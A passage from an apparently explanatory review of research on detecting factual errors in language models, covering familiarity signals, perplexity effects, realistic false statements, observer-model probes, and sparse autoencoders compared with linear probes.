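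Real questions show a similar pattern. The researchers grouped SimpleQA questions by how much the things named in the question and in the model's answer overlapped in Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, detection got worse as the overlap rose, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. GPT-5 also became more confident and more consistent as the overlap rose, but the researchers could not test probes on it because they had no access to its activations.

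When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Its answer is linked much more strongly to the words "computer scientist" than to Adve's name. When a subject is obscure, the other words in the question can therefore lead the model to a confident error. A test that blocks only the subject's name might classify such an error as unassociated.

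*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) also found that models detected a larger share of false statements when they knew more about the relation in question, which is a reason to doubt that errors about rare subjects are always easier to detect. This may be because the models were judging finished sentences. A model needs some information about a fighter to notice that a sentence gives the wrong home town, whereas a probe that detects guessing needs only signs that the model has no such information.

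### True facts that look like guesses

Suppose one of the three documents about the obscure chess player did give his year of birth, and the model learned it. A familiarity detector might still flag the date because the model associates so little else with his name.

The sorting rule in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests that this can happen. Its cut-off is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The paper doesn't report how famous the people in those questions were, but the model probably declined questions about the lesser-known ones most often.

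Unfamiliar wording causes trouble too. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, negations, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each set of statements had become by its average perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable. In the OLMo models, it closely followed how often short sequences of words from the statements appeared in the public training data.

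Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.96 when the statements were in their original form. When the researchers rewrote the statements, the AUC fell as perplexity rose, even though they trained new probes on each rewritten set. It also fell on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. These results show that the difference between true and false statements shrinks in unfamiliar text, but not that the probes mistake unfamiliar true statements for false ones.

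*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models and included statements that were neither true nor false. Probes with only two labels often confidently classified these statements as true or false, while probes with a third label did much better overall. A warning system for rare subjects probably also needs a third label, for claims that the model has no basis to judge.

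### When the false statements are realistic

Some of the best-known evidence that models represent truth comes from a set of simple statements that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a random value, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" or a claim that zebras fly. A probe can reject such statements because they are implausible.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced the original results, then made the test harder in two steps. First, they replaced the random errors with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. Next, they used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. They asked each question ten times, kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. The table shows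 the probes' average accuracy at the best layer.

| Statements to classify | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| True facts and random errors | 83% | 71% |
| True facts and plausible errors | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own right and wrong answers | 59% | 58% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The last row is a useful test of the familiarity explanation because the right and wrong answers came from the same questions, so the subject was equally familiar in both. In that test, the probes did little better than guessing.

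The test is also unusually hard. If a model gives two names equal probability, its activations may contain nothing that favours the true one. Obeso and colleagues' trivia test, which left out such borderline questions, was much easier, and ordinary use falls somewhere between the two. Servedio and colleagues' set with plausible errors also left out true facts that the model found improbable, so the 77% and 65% are weak evidence about rare facts.

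Some evidence suggests that probes learn more than surface plausibility. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on short question answering. But the paper cautions that such probes may detect widely held beliefs rather than truth. The two coincide for most well-known facts, but hardly anyone has a belief about an obscure player's year of birth, so a probe that detects common belief would be of little use there.

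### The writer's ignorance or the reader's surprise?

A probe that detects a model's failure to recall a fact should work best on that model's own activations, whereas one that mainly detects obscure questions should work nearly as well on another model's.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's vectors at the end of a question, whether it would answer correctly. They then tried the same prediction using another model's vectors for the same question. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions, another model's vectors worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the questions, which helps explain this result. Models learn from similar web text, so a fact that is rare for one is usually rare for the others.

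The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these questions, a model's own vectors predicted its success better than the other model's vectors did, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, as we would expect if it came from recall. There was no advantage on mathematics questions.

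So a model's activations contain some information about its own recall that another model's lack. But the 5% is not a good estimate of how much this adds in ordinary use, because the outside probe is at a disadvantage when the two models disagree. In those cases, any information in the other model's vectors about its own success points to the wrong answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gave models the question and the proposed answer, and found that they had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness, even at 70 billion parameters.

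Probes can also check text that another model has written. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model process a document, a question and a response without generating anything. A linear classifier used the observer's vectors, averaged over the response, to predict whether the response contained claims that the document did not support. With four observers, the AUC was 0.88–0.89 on responses from six models, including GPT-4. Leaving one of these six models out of the training data lowered the AUC by at most about 0.02.

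The paper presents its method of probing a separate model as new, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had already done this for summaries and short stories. In the stories, a false ending might have a bald character get a haircut. A reader can detect such errors from the text alone, so the probe doesn't need to detect anything about the writer's knowledge.

An answer recalled from the weights comes with no such evidence. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on question-answering data without documents, the AUC on the same test fell to 0.64–0.72. Those probes differed in other ways, so the missing documents may explain only part of the drop. The result concerns errors in using documents, so it doesn't show how well an observer would detect invented facts.

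An observer could still help detect false associations. If it has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, it may catch the claim that he was born in Chicago, even when that error looks like normal recall inside the writer. For the obscure chess player, the observer probably has no more information than the writer. It can detect that models often invent this kind of statement, but it can't tell an invented date from a true one.

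### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Sparse autoencoders might in principle separate a signal of error from the many other things in a model's vectors. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector on this idea for Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they calculated

E = ‖h − μ‖²

where h lists the strengths of the autoencoder's latents and μ is their average over factual examples. The difference in E between wrong and right answers grew sharply from layer 23 to layer 35. In those layers, they selected the 100 latents that most raised the score of the wrong answer relative to the right one, and trained a linear classifier on them.

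| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Small neural network on ordinary activations | 0.79 | 0.64 |

These AUCs come from 360 test examples of the kind used in training (HaluEval) and 4,000 trivia examples of a different kind. On the trivia, HalluSAE's lead almost disappears over HaloScope, which is designed to learn without labels. The comparison also lacks the most informative baseline, an ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples and the same 13 layers. Without it, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the autoencoder, the choice of layers, or combining several layers. The paper also gives two different accuracies on HaluEval, 82.8% and 85.6%, for what appears to be the same detector.

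Broader comparisons make a large advantage for sparse autoencoders unlikely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them with simple methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using the same Gemma model as HalluSAE. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. They also did no better when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, conditions in which a small set of clean features might have helped most.

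Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that this happens because an autoencoder only approximates the original vector, so a classifier trained on its latents has less information. They describe a second large comparison, covering 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods also did better. Neither comparison tested detection of factual errors, so HalluSAE could be an exception. Peng and colleagues also note that some newer results are more favourable to autoencoders.

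They argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding patterns that researchers did not know to look for. One HalluSAE latent is active when the model wrongly gives the year as 1993, and another when it confuses pairs such as Tesla and Edison. Someone could then train a plain probe to catch these errors.

### A warning about support instead of truth

A detector of familiarity may be good enough for many rare subjects. If a model has learned nothing about a person's year of birth, its activations can't show whether its guess happens to be true. A detector that distinguishes recall from guessing can still warn the reader that the date has little support, which is the most useful warning available. On this view, the detector should flag even a lucky guess, because the reader should check it anyway.

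Such a warning would still miss many errors. A model that learned the chess player's misprinted year, 1942, from dozens of websites has plenty of support for it, as does a model that places Obama's birth in Chicago. Catching these errors requires an outside source or a model that has learned the right answer.

The signal also has to measure how much support the model has for a specific attribute of a specific subject. Familiarity with George Washington is not evidence that the model has learned where he was educated, and a surname can make a guess about a stranger's nationality look well supported. Most current detectors were not trained to measure this support. Their labels mark whether an answer is true, so training penalises a probe for flagging a lucky guess and for not flagging a widely copied error.

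Researchers could instead label answers by whether the training data states the fact. The experiment with fictional surnames came close to this because its detectors had to recognise people who were missing from the data. Most of the detectors failed when correlations were strong. To label answers about real facts this way, researchers would need a model with open training data, such as OLMo-2.
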